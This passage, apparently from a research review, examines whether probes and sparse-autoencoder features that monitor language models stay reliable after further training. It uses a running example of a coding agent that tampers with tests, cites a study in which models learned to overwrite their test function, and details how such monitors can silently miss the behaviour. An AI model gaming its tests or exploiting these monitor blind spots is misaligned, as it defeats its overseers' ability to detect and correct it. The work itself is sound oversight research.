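A frozen probe can score higher on the updated model than on the base model and still do worse than a probe refitted on the update. In all eight pairings, a probe fitted on the updated model did better on XSTest than the original probe did on the base model, so the two classes had become easier to tell apart. When Tsatsos moved the frozen Qwen2.5-14B probe to the chat version, its OR-Bench score rose from 0.702 to 0.755, but a refitted probe reached 0.815.

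The threshold held up less well. Tsatsos counted how many harmless but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts the probes flagged at the default threshold of zero. The probes flagged 29 to 42% on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68% on the distilled models, with almost no change in AUC. Here the scores drifted upwards, so a company would have noticed more false alarms.

### After reinforcement learning

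The patch in the running example involves reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used it to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. In one version, the models could overwrite the function that tested their code. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of held-out problems and Llama hacked 78.9%. Models trained without this access hacked 2.5% and 1.9%, respectively, when later given it.

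Wu and Tang measured three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that concept, none of them about code. They took the average difference in activations over 60 pairs as the concept's direction and checked it on the other 20. They did this for the original model, the model trained without write access, and the model that had learned to hack. Each direction from the two trained models had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original model's direction for the same concept, even though the models' behaviour had changed almost completely.

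That supports reusing a frozen probe's direction, but it does not establish that a fixed threshold still works. If training adds the same vector to every activation, the difference between two averages does not change, so the cosine stays at exactly 1 however far the scores shift. A cosine of 0.99 also allows a rotation of 8°, which can push many scores below the threshold if the activations lie far from the origin, as the previous section showed.

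Another reason for caution is that Wu and Tang averaged raw activations. A few coordinates of a language model's activations can have very large values, and these dominate a raw cosine. In Tsatsos's largest model, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions was 0.976, but it fell to 0.861 after dividing each coordinate by its typical spread. Wu and Tang's sentences were also very different from the code that reinforcement learning had been shaping, so their activations may have been the least likely to change.

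Wu and Tang report that the average score along the shortcut direction stayed flat in training runs without write access, which is evidence against a large general shift. With write access, the average rose as hacking spread, and the scores separated hacking runs from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. A direction derived from ordinary sentences could therefore track hacking in code. Wu and Tang did not patch the exploit afterwards, so their experiment does not show how the score changes as hacking declines.

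Reinforcement learning sometimes changes a model very little. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried three or four checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. The activations for each prompt had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the originals, an angle of about 1° at most, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Distillation moved the activations by roughly 16° to 38°. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main study because a model that has hardly changed can't be used to test whether a probe survives change. The results do show that a drift of 1° need not harm a probe. The effect depends on the drift's direction, and random noise added to activations may do damage that a real update of the same angle does not.

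Other training runs change the model more. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe, described in the previous section, lost 15 points of accuracy during reinforcement learning on code. Knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is not enough to predict what will happen to a probe.

### Continued training and pretraining

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes on language models of at most 160 million parameters and then continued to train the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance in all three runs. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations restored the probes' original performance every time, so the models still contained the information that the probes could no longer detect.

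Dingeto also produced the opposite outcome, using a tool that describes an activation in words and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. One natural way to improve such a tool is to train the language model as well, pulling its activations towards their rebuilt versions. The rebuilt versions leave out detail, so the pull tends to remove that detail from the activations too. In small models trained on template stories, this removed facts that a probe could previously read, such as the name of a place. It happened at every strength of the pull that Dingeto tried, while the model predicted text as well as before. Freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so realigning the old probes could not restore it.

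Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the fresh probes were linear. In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, decision trees still found a faint trace of the suppressed feature after linear probes had failed. Even so, the collapse is a counterexample to the idea that a refitted probe will always recover the signal.

A readable signal can also fade when training stops supporting it. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with extra linear outputs trained to identify which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. Independent probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto removed the extra outputs and continued with ordinary training, fitting new probes at each stage. The AUC fell to 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 in a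 model that never had the extra outputs. The signal eroded in the same way on new text of the original kind, so the change in text source was not the cause. The ordinary training had no objective that opposed the signal. Presumably, keeping the words readable took up capacity that the model used for other things once the extra outputs were gone.

Some probes have kept most of their predictive power for over a million steps of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on public checkpoints of OLMo3-7B to predict whether a checkpoint would answer a given benchmark question correctly. The best probe was a small transformer that took the activations of every layer as input. Fitted at step 200,000, it had an AUC of 0.764 there and 0.751 on the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the AUC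 of a probe fitted at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end of pretraining.

Liu and colleagues' second probe was a LoRA adapter trained to turn the checkpoint itself into a predictor of success. Fitted at step 200,000, it fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on the final checkpoint. They attribute the decay to the adapter's dependence on the exact weights it was trained to modify. Ordinary linear probes were uninformative in this comparison because they reached only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were fitted on.

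The durable probe may last partly because hard questions stay hard from one checkpoint to the next, and a small transformer with access to the first layer can read the question almost directly. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint. The model's true success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's predicted rate fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The AUC on the damaged model was still 0.76. The probe still ranked the questions well but missed more than two thirds of the decline, as one would expect if it mainly detects question difficulty. A company tracking whether a disposition is disappearing needs an accurate rate, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

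### Text positions and the answer position

Whether a probe still works after the model is updated can depend on which token's activation it uses. A language model produces its answer from the activation at the last token. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock fitted a probe on one version and tested it on the other, once with activations averaged over the text's tokens and once with the activation at the last position of the prompt.

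At the text positions, the probes transferred well, losing at most 0.15 in *d*′ on average at any depth. At the last position, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For scale, a fall in *d*′ from 2.7 to 1.5 lowers the AUC from 0.97 to 0.86. Refitted probes at the last position still worked, but in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one collection of texts after post-training. So post-training reorganised the information at this position and, in some models, degraded it.

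The result for the text positions is weaker than it looks because most of the probes on two of the three collections already had the maximum score, where a modest loss would not show. The short chat messages left room for a loss, and the largest was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations by its own averages and spreads before testing, which removes any general shift or stretch. This is a fair way to study direction, but a frozen probe with a fixed threshold is applied without that rescaling.

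Laubrock's experiments on two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, show why the position matters. Replacing one version's activations with the other's at the text tokens in layer 16 of 32 did not change the answers. Replacing them at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the versions. A probe that read the text positions at this depth would have indicated no problem, though the model now judged the texts differently.

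Refitting a probe for each version of a model can also mislead, because probes fitted on the same examples and labels can measure different things. Laubrock fitted a truth probe on plain geography statements in each version of a model, then applied it to negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked the negated statements backwards, with AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, a probe fitted in the same way reached 0.69 and 0.98.

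### Realignment, step by step

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples from the later checkpoint, which are scarce after a patch. Realignment works without labels by estimating how the activation space has moved and reversing that movement, so that the old probe fits again.

Researchers start with a few thousand ordinary prompts and run each through both checkpoints. For prompt *i* they record the activation *x*ᵢ at checkpoint A and *y*ᵢ at checkpoint B, at the same layer and token. The two activations form a pair because they come from the same text. They then look for a matrix *M* and an offset *c* that bring each *y*ᵢ as close as possible to its partner, by minimising

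Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − (*My*ᵢ + *c*)‖²

If *M* may be any matrix, the result is an affine map, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the space. Researchers can also require *M* to be a rotation or reflection. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Researchers subtract each checkpoint's average activation, compute the matrix Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢᵀ, factor it by singular value decomposition into *USV*ᵀ, and set *M* = *UV*ᵀ.

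The frozen probe can now score a new activation *y* from checkpoint B:

score = *w* · (*My* + *c*) + *b* = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *y* + (*b* + *w* · *c*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for checkpoint B, with new weights and a new offset, and obtaining it requires no labeling.

An affine map on 4,096-number activations has nearly 17 million adjustable entries. With fewer than about 4,000 prompts, it can match the pairs of old and new activations perfectly and still be useless on other prompts, so researchers have to test it on prompts they did not use for fitting. Duan did this and ran two controls to check for accidental success. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other shuffled the pairs, matching each old activation with the new activation of a different prompt, which keeps each checkpoint's overall distribution but destroys the correspondence between them. Both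 controls made the probes much worse than leaving them unrepaired, so the repair did depend on pairing activations from the same prompt.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 105 had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111. The criterion was generous, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better than that. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmful-request probes finished slightly above their starting AUC.

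The drift in Dingeto's models involved more than a rotation of the space or a change in a single feature. Dingeto applied increasingly flexible maps to one stale probe and to two probes carried between models trained from different random initial weights. Pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. Corrections confined to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while non-rotational corrections in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it.

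### Why ordinary prompts may not restore a rare property

In the earlier example of activations with two numbers, the probe has *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −2, honest runs lie at (1, 1), and tampering runs lie at (3, 1). If an update swaps the two numbers in every activation, an ordinary prompt at (2, 5) moves to (5, 2), so a map fitted on ordinary prompts swaps the numbers back. The map returns a tampering run from (1, 3) to (3, 1), where it gets a score of +1. Realignment works here even though the map was fitted without any tampering runs.

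Now suppose the update moves the tampering runs' activations to (1, 3) and leaves all others where they were. Because activations on ordinary prompts haven't changed, the best map is the identity. The probe therefore still misses the tampering runs, though a refitted probe would find them. A patch aimed at one exploit is more likely than a general update to cause this kind of local change.

The map can miss even a general change when ordinary prompts barely vary along the direction that matters. Researchers usually add a penalty on large entries to keep the map stable, as in ridge regression. With *n* pairs and a penalty λ, the fitted coefficient along a direction with standard deviation *s* shrinks to *ns*²/(*ns*² + λ) of its true value. With 1,000 pairs and a penalty of 1, a direction with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 99.9% of its coefficient, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01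 keeps 9%. If tampering lies along such a low-variance direction, the map erases most of it and the probe fails to detect it, even though checkpoint B encodes it clearly.

Harmful requests and personal data occur in ordinary text, so Duan's alignment prompts probably varied along the relevant directions. But a tendency to edit test files might not show up at all in a few thousand general prompts. The company could add recorded tampering runs from checkpoint A to the pairs by feeding the same transcripts to checkpoint B. However, B would then be processing a transcript of another model's tampering, and its activations might differ from those it would have when about to tamper itself.

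A realigned probe can also give false positives. A least-squares map predicts checkpoint A's activations from anything in B's activations that correlates with them. If A's activations shifted towards the tampering direction whenever a prompt mentioned test files, the map may reproduce that shift just because B's activations encode the mention. The probe would then score runs highly even when B has no inclination to tamper.

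### Stitching and relative representations

Model stitching tests compatibility without a probe. Researchers run the lower layers of one network and pass the activations to the upper layers of another, sometimes through a trained map. If the combined network works well, the upper layers can use the activations they receive. The map may be unnecessary when two checkpoints descend from the same weights. Laubrock stitched OLMo 2 and Apertus versions directly, and the hybrids still predicted text fluently.

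The stitched models also showed that a change in behaviour began in the early layers. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus separated AI from human texts with an AUC of about 0.62, while the version after supervised fine-tuning was at chance. When the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the AUC was 0.66. When the sources were swapped, it was 0.36. Probes at the text positions nevertheless transferred almost perfectly.

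An AUC of 0.36 is well below that of either parent, so a hybrid can fail in ways that neither parent does. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on judging whether assorted factual statements were true, a judgement that post-training had hardly altered. The hybrids' performance stayed close to that of their parents. However, performance on this control was far from chance, and Laubrock points out that small disturbances can reorder the answers more easily when a judgement is close to chance.

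Relative representations remove the need to fit a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues proposed them in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2023). One chooses a fixed set of anchor inputs, with activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, and describes every other activation by its similarity to them:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ))

Each checkpoint computes its own activations for the same anchors. Rotating the whole space, or scaling it evenly, leaves every cosine the same. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the anchor (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.89. Rotating both by 90° gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), which have the same cosine. A probe fitted on the cosines *r*(*x*) at checkpoint A could work on checkpoint B without adjustment if the update only rotated and evenly scaled the space.

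In Dingeto's small models, rotation explained only half the loss, so relative representations would probably have recovered only part of it. A shift common to all activations also changes the cosines, unless one first subtracts the average activation. Choosing anchors raises the same difficulty as choosing alignment prompts. If no anchor has a component along the tampering direction, tampering barely changes the similarities, and a probe on *r*(*x*) will not detect it.

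### Why the results disagree

Duan counted large drops in about half of the fine-tuned cells, while Tsatsos found almost no loss after heavier training. Much of this conflict comes from the choice of monitor. Tsatsos used XSTest, as did Duan for the refusal monitor, and on these prompts the two studies broadly agree. Duan's refusal monitor had a median loss of 0.005 and no failures. The large drops came mostly from Duan's other monitors, especially the one for personal data, and Tsatsos tested nothing comparable.

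The probes' initial quality explains less of the gap. Tsatsos's probes started at an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, lower than Duan's 0.993, because Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its fitting data. The same loss of separation should lower a weaker probe's AUC more, yet these probes lost almost none. In Tsatsos's successor models, the classes had also moved further apart, which would have offset some of the misalignment.

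The type of update clearly matters when comparing quantization with fine-tuning, which Duan measured using the same probes on the same models. It does not explain the differences among the fine-tuning studies. Distillation on 800,000 samples changed activations substantially without damaging the probes, while training a small adapter often did damage them. The content of the training data may matter more than the amount of change, but the evidence is mixed. Training on personal data was associated with fragile personal-data probes, but training on refusals did not damage refusal probes.

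Token position is a strong candidate for explaining why Duan's and Tsatsos's results differ, but no one has tested it directly across these studies. Duan read the final token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer. Tsatsos fed in the raw text and averaged the last eight tokens, most of which belong to the request. Laubrock's comparison suggests that post-training would affect probes on the final chat token more. Testing this would require running Duan's monitors on Tsatsos's models at both positions.

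The layer seems to matter mainly in combination with position. Tsatsos checked every layer of every model and found a maximum loss of 0.030. In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning degraded the probes at most depths, with QLoRA doing the most harm in the middle layers. Laubrock found that the loss grew with depth at the last position and stayed small at the text positions.

Some of the disagreement comes only from what the researchers measured. Duan reported the share of cells beyond a cut-off, which highlights the bad cases, while Tsatsos reported averages over eight groups of prompts. Those averages include bad cases too. For the distilled Llama model, read at one fixed layer, the AUC loss was 0.125 on prompts about historical events, against an average of 0.019. All of these figures are AUCs or derived from them, so they don't measure how well a probe works at a fixed threshold.

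Dingeto's results and those of Liu and colleagues differ more, but their experiments also had little in common. Dingeto's probes read fixed facts from small models, in which 1,500 training steps may have changed a lot. Liu and colleagues used a nonlinear probe with access to every layer, on much larger models already 200,000 steps into pretraining, to predict something that may depend mostly on the question. Neither result reliably predicts how a linear probe for cheating would perform on a model that has just been patched.

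## Dictionary features after further training

Training a linear probe requires labeled examples, so researchers have to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and developers have published large ones for many open models. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To see what further training changed, researchers often run the later checkpoint's activations through one of these published dictionaries without retraining it. If a named feature no longer fires, they have to ask whether the dictionary could detect the property in the later checkpoint.

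### From activations to feature strengths

For each feature *j*, a sparse autoencoder has a direction for reading, *e*ⱼ, a direction for writing, *d*ⱼ, and an offset *b*ⱼ. The encoder first computes a raw score,

*s*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ · (*x* − *c*) + *b*ⱼ

where *c* is a constant vector, so each feature reads the activation as a linear probe does. The encoder then sets nearly all the scores to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* highest scores, and a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The remaining scores are the strengths *f*ⱼ by which the decoder multiplies the writing directions when it rebuilds the activation. The reconstruction error ε is the part of *x* that the active features fail to rebuild.

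On a later checkpoint, a known feature can fire differently, or new content can fall into the reconstruction error ε. Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has two features, which read and write the first and second number, each with a threshold of 1. The first feature is labeled "editing a test file". At checkpoint A, a tampering run lies at (2, 3, 0), so the features have strengths 2 and 3 and the error is zero. At checkpoint B, the first feature might be zero on the same kind of run for any of three reasons. If the run lies at (0.9, 3, 0), the first number is just under the threshold, and the 0.9 goes into the error. If it lies at (0, 5, 0), the content has moved to the second feature, and the error is still zero. If it lies at (0, 3, 2), the content has moved to a direction for which the dictionary has no feature, and the error is (0, 0, 2).

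### Base dictionaries on chat models

In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether a dictionary fitted on a base model still works on the chat version. They used two measures. Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. Loss recovered measures whether the model can still predict text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at one layer:

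loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal prediction loss, *L*ᵣ the loss with rebuilt activations, and *L*₀ the loss with zeros in their place. For the base dictionary on Mistral 7B's chat version, these losses were 1.70, 1.80 and 10.37, which gives 98.85%.

| Chat model | Dictionary fitted on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% |
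| Mistral 7B | Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the reconstructed activations were much less accurate than a constant guess. The researchers traced this to the weights, which differed far more between Gemma's base and chat versions than between those of the other models. On Qwen, the base model's dictionary recovered more of the loss than the chat model's own dictionary but explained much less of the variance.

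These figures exclude activations with abnormally large norms, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker or at line breaks. When they were included, the variance that the base dictionary explained on Mistral's chat model fell to 32.2%, but loss recovered fell only to 98.38%. The base dictionary had been trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations brought the variance explained back up to 65.4%.

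A dictionary can miss a rare feature and still have high loss recovery, because loss recovery is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a feature for tampering matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5, a very large error. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, and Mistral's loss recovery falls by 0.006 percentage points. The gap between the two Mistral dictionaries was nearly 30 times as large, and the researchers reasonably treated it as small. On text without tampering, the missing feature would have no effect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on loss, so a good loss figure does not show that training found meaningful features.

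Variance explained can also mislead, because a dictionary can score well on a model that barely predicts text. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half the weights set to zero. For one pruning method, the dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance, against 98.9% on the intact model. The paper concludes that people who prune this way can keep their old dictionaries, even though pruning had raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, from 64 to about 34,000.

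A failed transfer does not show that information has been lost. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained five copies of a two-layer transformer from different starting points and applied one copy's dictionary to the others. The variance explained was negative at every internal site. Rotating each copy's activations into the first copy's coordinates raised it to within 0.025 of the first copy's own score. This is the same realignment used for frozen probes, and it works here because one rotation corrects every feature at once. However, random vectors with the same average and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activations, which scored 0.976 to 0.990.

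### Feature drift

Base dictionaries transfer well to chat models, and *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this is because fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's features and changes when they fire. The paper found the 2024 explanation, that fine-tuning leaves the activations much as they were, incomplete. It compared the base and chat versions of six models on the same web text, and the cosine between their activations was below 0.9 on roughly 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Yet the base dictionaries left only 7 to 8% more variance unexplained on chat models and chat data than on the material they were trained on.

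To test this, they compared the active features on the tokens where the two versions diverged. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Since each activation has 100 active features, between 18 and 67 of them were the same. They also divided the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the base and chat activations, and got 0.3 to 0.7. Because this ratio is below 1, the dictionary captures some of what is specific to the chat model, but the remaining error is large enough to contain a lot of new content. A frozen base dictionary has no features for new concepts, and a decent reconstruction from old features cannot rule such concepts out.

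The strongest evidence for feature drift comes from refusal. Earlier work had found a single direction in the activations that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues computed that direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then picked the 64 features that fired most selectively on harmful requests, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 features were on both lists, so a company that chose its features using the base model would have been monitoring 59 that were not in the chat model's top 64.

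They next tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted sum of the 64 writing directions. The reconstruction from the chat model's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, and the one from the base model's features had 0.34. Removing the chat reconstruction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing the base reconstruction cut it only to about 0.7. Adding the chat reconstruction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base reconstruction made it refuse fewer than 5%. So existing features firing in new circumstances accounted for much of the refusal behaviour.

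A cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. The remainder lies either in features outside the top 64 or outside the dictionary altogether. Some of the difference between the two lists may come from taking the activations at different tokens. The base model has no chat format, so its activations came from the line break after the request, while the chat model's came from the last token of the format.

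A dictionary fitted on both checkpoints avoids the bias towards the earlier one. Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature 4,974 in one is unrelated to feature 4,974 in the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore pooled activations from a model and all its later checkpoints and trained a single dictionary on them. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially over 13 checkpoints, and the largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The strengthened features fired mainly on operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised its share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained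 model's 17.5%.

This seems encouraging for reusing a dictionary after reinforcement learning, as does a result from *SAEPO* (2026), which reports that 94 to 97% of the 1,000 features that fired most often in Qwen3-1.7B were still among the top 1,000 after such training. But neither measure is sensitive to rare features. Du and colleagues average a feature's strength over all examples, so a feature that fires on one example in 1,000 contributes little to their measure. *SAEPO* counts only the 1,000 most frequent features, which are unlikely to include one for tampering.

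How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. From layer 1 to layer 23, a dictionary trained on the base model worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own dictionary. At layer 27, the deepest layer tested, it damaged the model's predictions much more.

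### Does a changed reading mean a changed model?

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B and encoded their activations with frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. Three copies each trained on 2,000 examples of either logical inference, mathematics or harmful requests, and the fourth trained on 50 examples of calling software tools. On held-out text, the activations before and after training had an average cosine of at least 0.96 at every layer tested. The feature strengths diverged much more, with a cosine of 0.557 at layer 22 after training on logical inference, measured with the largest dictionary.

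Chopra argues that because the dictionaries stay frozen, "any change in latent outputs after fine-tuning reflects a genuine representational shift". This must be right in the narrow sense that the activations have changed, since a frozen dictionary is a fixed function and would otherwise give the same feature strengths for the same text. But the concept named by a feature may not have changed, and a large change in the strengths does not necessarily mean a large change in the model.

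A threshold can turn small changes in raw scores into large changes in feature strengths. Suppose the threshold is 1 and, of ten features, five have a raw score of 1.1 and five have 0.9. If the two groups swap scores during training, the raw scores before and after have a cosine of 0.98, but the strengths have a cosine of 0 because no feature is active both times. Features can also fall below the threshold without any training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that went silent when inputs were combined, and separated those with raw scores near zero from those with clearly negative scores. Of the features lost in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the same dictionary typically found 50 to 80% active at earlier layers, so their silence at one layer did not mean that the concept had never been present.

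The raw cosine may also exaggerate the contrast. Activations often share a large average vector, which pushes every cosine towards 1. If that average makes up 90% of the squared length, two activations with a raw cosine of 0.96 have a cosine of only 0.6 once the average is subtracted. The fall to 0.557 might then have little to do with the dictionary. Chopra could have separated these possibilities by randomly changing the original activations by the same amount and measuring how far the strengths moved, but reports no such control.

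What appears to have changed also depends on the dictionary's size. Chopra sorted the most disrupted features into categories, including one for concepts unrelated to the training task. In the same model fine-tuned for tool calling, at layer 22, this category held 42.5% of the most disrupted features with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, 26% with 65,000 and 12% with 262,000.

Chopra also finds that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most, with 30 features flipped at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the method, because Chopra looked for unusually disruptive directions of change and listed the top ten flipped features for each. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The number of such directions may be meaningful, but it doesn't measure how many features changed in total.

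A model can also change without changing its feature readings. If training adds a vector at right angles to every reading direction *e*ⱼ, no raw score moves and the whole vector goes into the reconstruction error. In practice there are far more features than dimensions, so a vector is rarely at right angles to all of them. But the readings still stay the same if the vector leaves the scores of active features unchanged and doesn't push any silent feature over its threshold.

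Dictionaries trained on two models at once have also produced false differences between them. A crosscoder learns one set of features, with a separate decoder vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the base model shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the usual sparsity penalty can shrink this vector to zero even when the base model uses the concept, or can leave the base model's version of the concept in other features. Many apparently chat-only features were artefacts of this kind, and a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule produced far fewer of them. The reverse error would make a feature seem to have vanished after a patch.

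### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary trained on general text favours common concepts, because a feature for a rare concept does little to reduce the average error. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe a dictionary for a large model that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for individual coffee shops. A dictionary may need a billion features to reliably include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The paper reports that a Gemma-2b dictionary fine-tuned on physics text covered a much higher share of rare physics terms than one fine-tuned on general web text. A model's own decision to delete a failing test may hardly occur in the text that developers use for dictionaries, although code that deletes such tests is not that rare on the internet.

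A dictionary's features also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the seed. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for part of Llama 3 8B had a counterpart under another seed. On a smaller model, the research group EleutherAI found matches for 53% of the features in a 32,000-feature dictionary. When a third dictionary was added to the comparison, 35% of the first one's features still had no match, and some of these were easy to interpret. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Borobia and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which two features match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, and found matches for 1.1 to 3.9% of features.

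*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained dictionary. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones tended to fire rarely, on particular surface forms. Unstable features can still reflect real structure. In a synthetic model, different dictionaries recovered the same small subspace but divided it into features differently. Someone tracking a rare property would do better to follow the whole subspace than a single feature inside it.

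Even a common concept may have no single feature. In feature splitting, several features share the concept. Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for "tampering" and one for "deleting an assertion". Both should fire whenever a run deletes an assertion. But if the deletion feature's decoder direction includes the tampering direction, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with the deletion feature alone. Training favours using fewer active features, so the tampering feature then fires on every kind of tampering except deletions. If a patch leaves deletions as the only remaining exploit, the tampering feature stops firing while tampering continues. EleutherAI suspects absorption in its own dictionaries because many features without a counterpart fired more often than features found with all three seeds.

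A concept that forms a curve or surface will almost inevitably be split across several features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, temperatures, colours and years. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. A handful of directions could span each shape, but none of the autoencoders used such a compact group. Instead, many partly redundant features each covered a small region. For years, most dictionaries had features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. An update that moved the activations a short way along the curve would turn off one feature and turn on its neighbour, even though the model's concept of a year was intact. Bhalla and colleagues think this also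 partly explains why features depend on the seed, since one curve can be cut into regions in many equally good ways. Grouping features by which ones fire together worked better than grouping them by direction.

The dictionary's reconstruction error also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that much of the error can be predicted from the activation, and that a nonlinear part of it stays constant as the dictionary grows if the number of active features is fixed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains how a concept can remain in the error. If the concept varies widely while the existing features are inactive, no small adjustment to any of them reduces the error enough to lower the training loss, so training can settle without learning the concept. The clearest signs of missing structure appeared when the researchers applied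 dictionaries trained on web text to code. Some features that tracked formatting on the web fired on whitespace in code. A dictionary trained on general text may therefore be unreliable for studying a coding agent even before anyone patches the model.

### Testing whether a property is beyond the dictionary's reach

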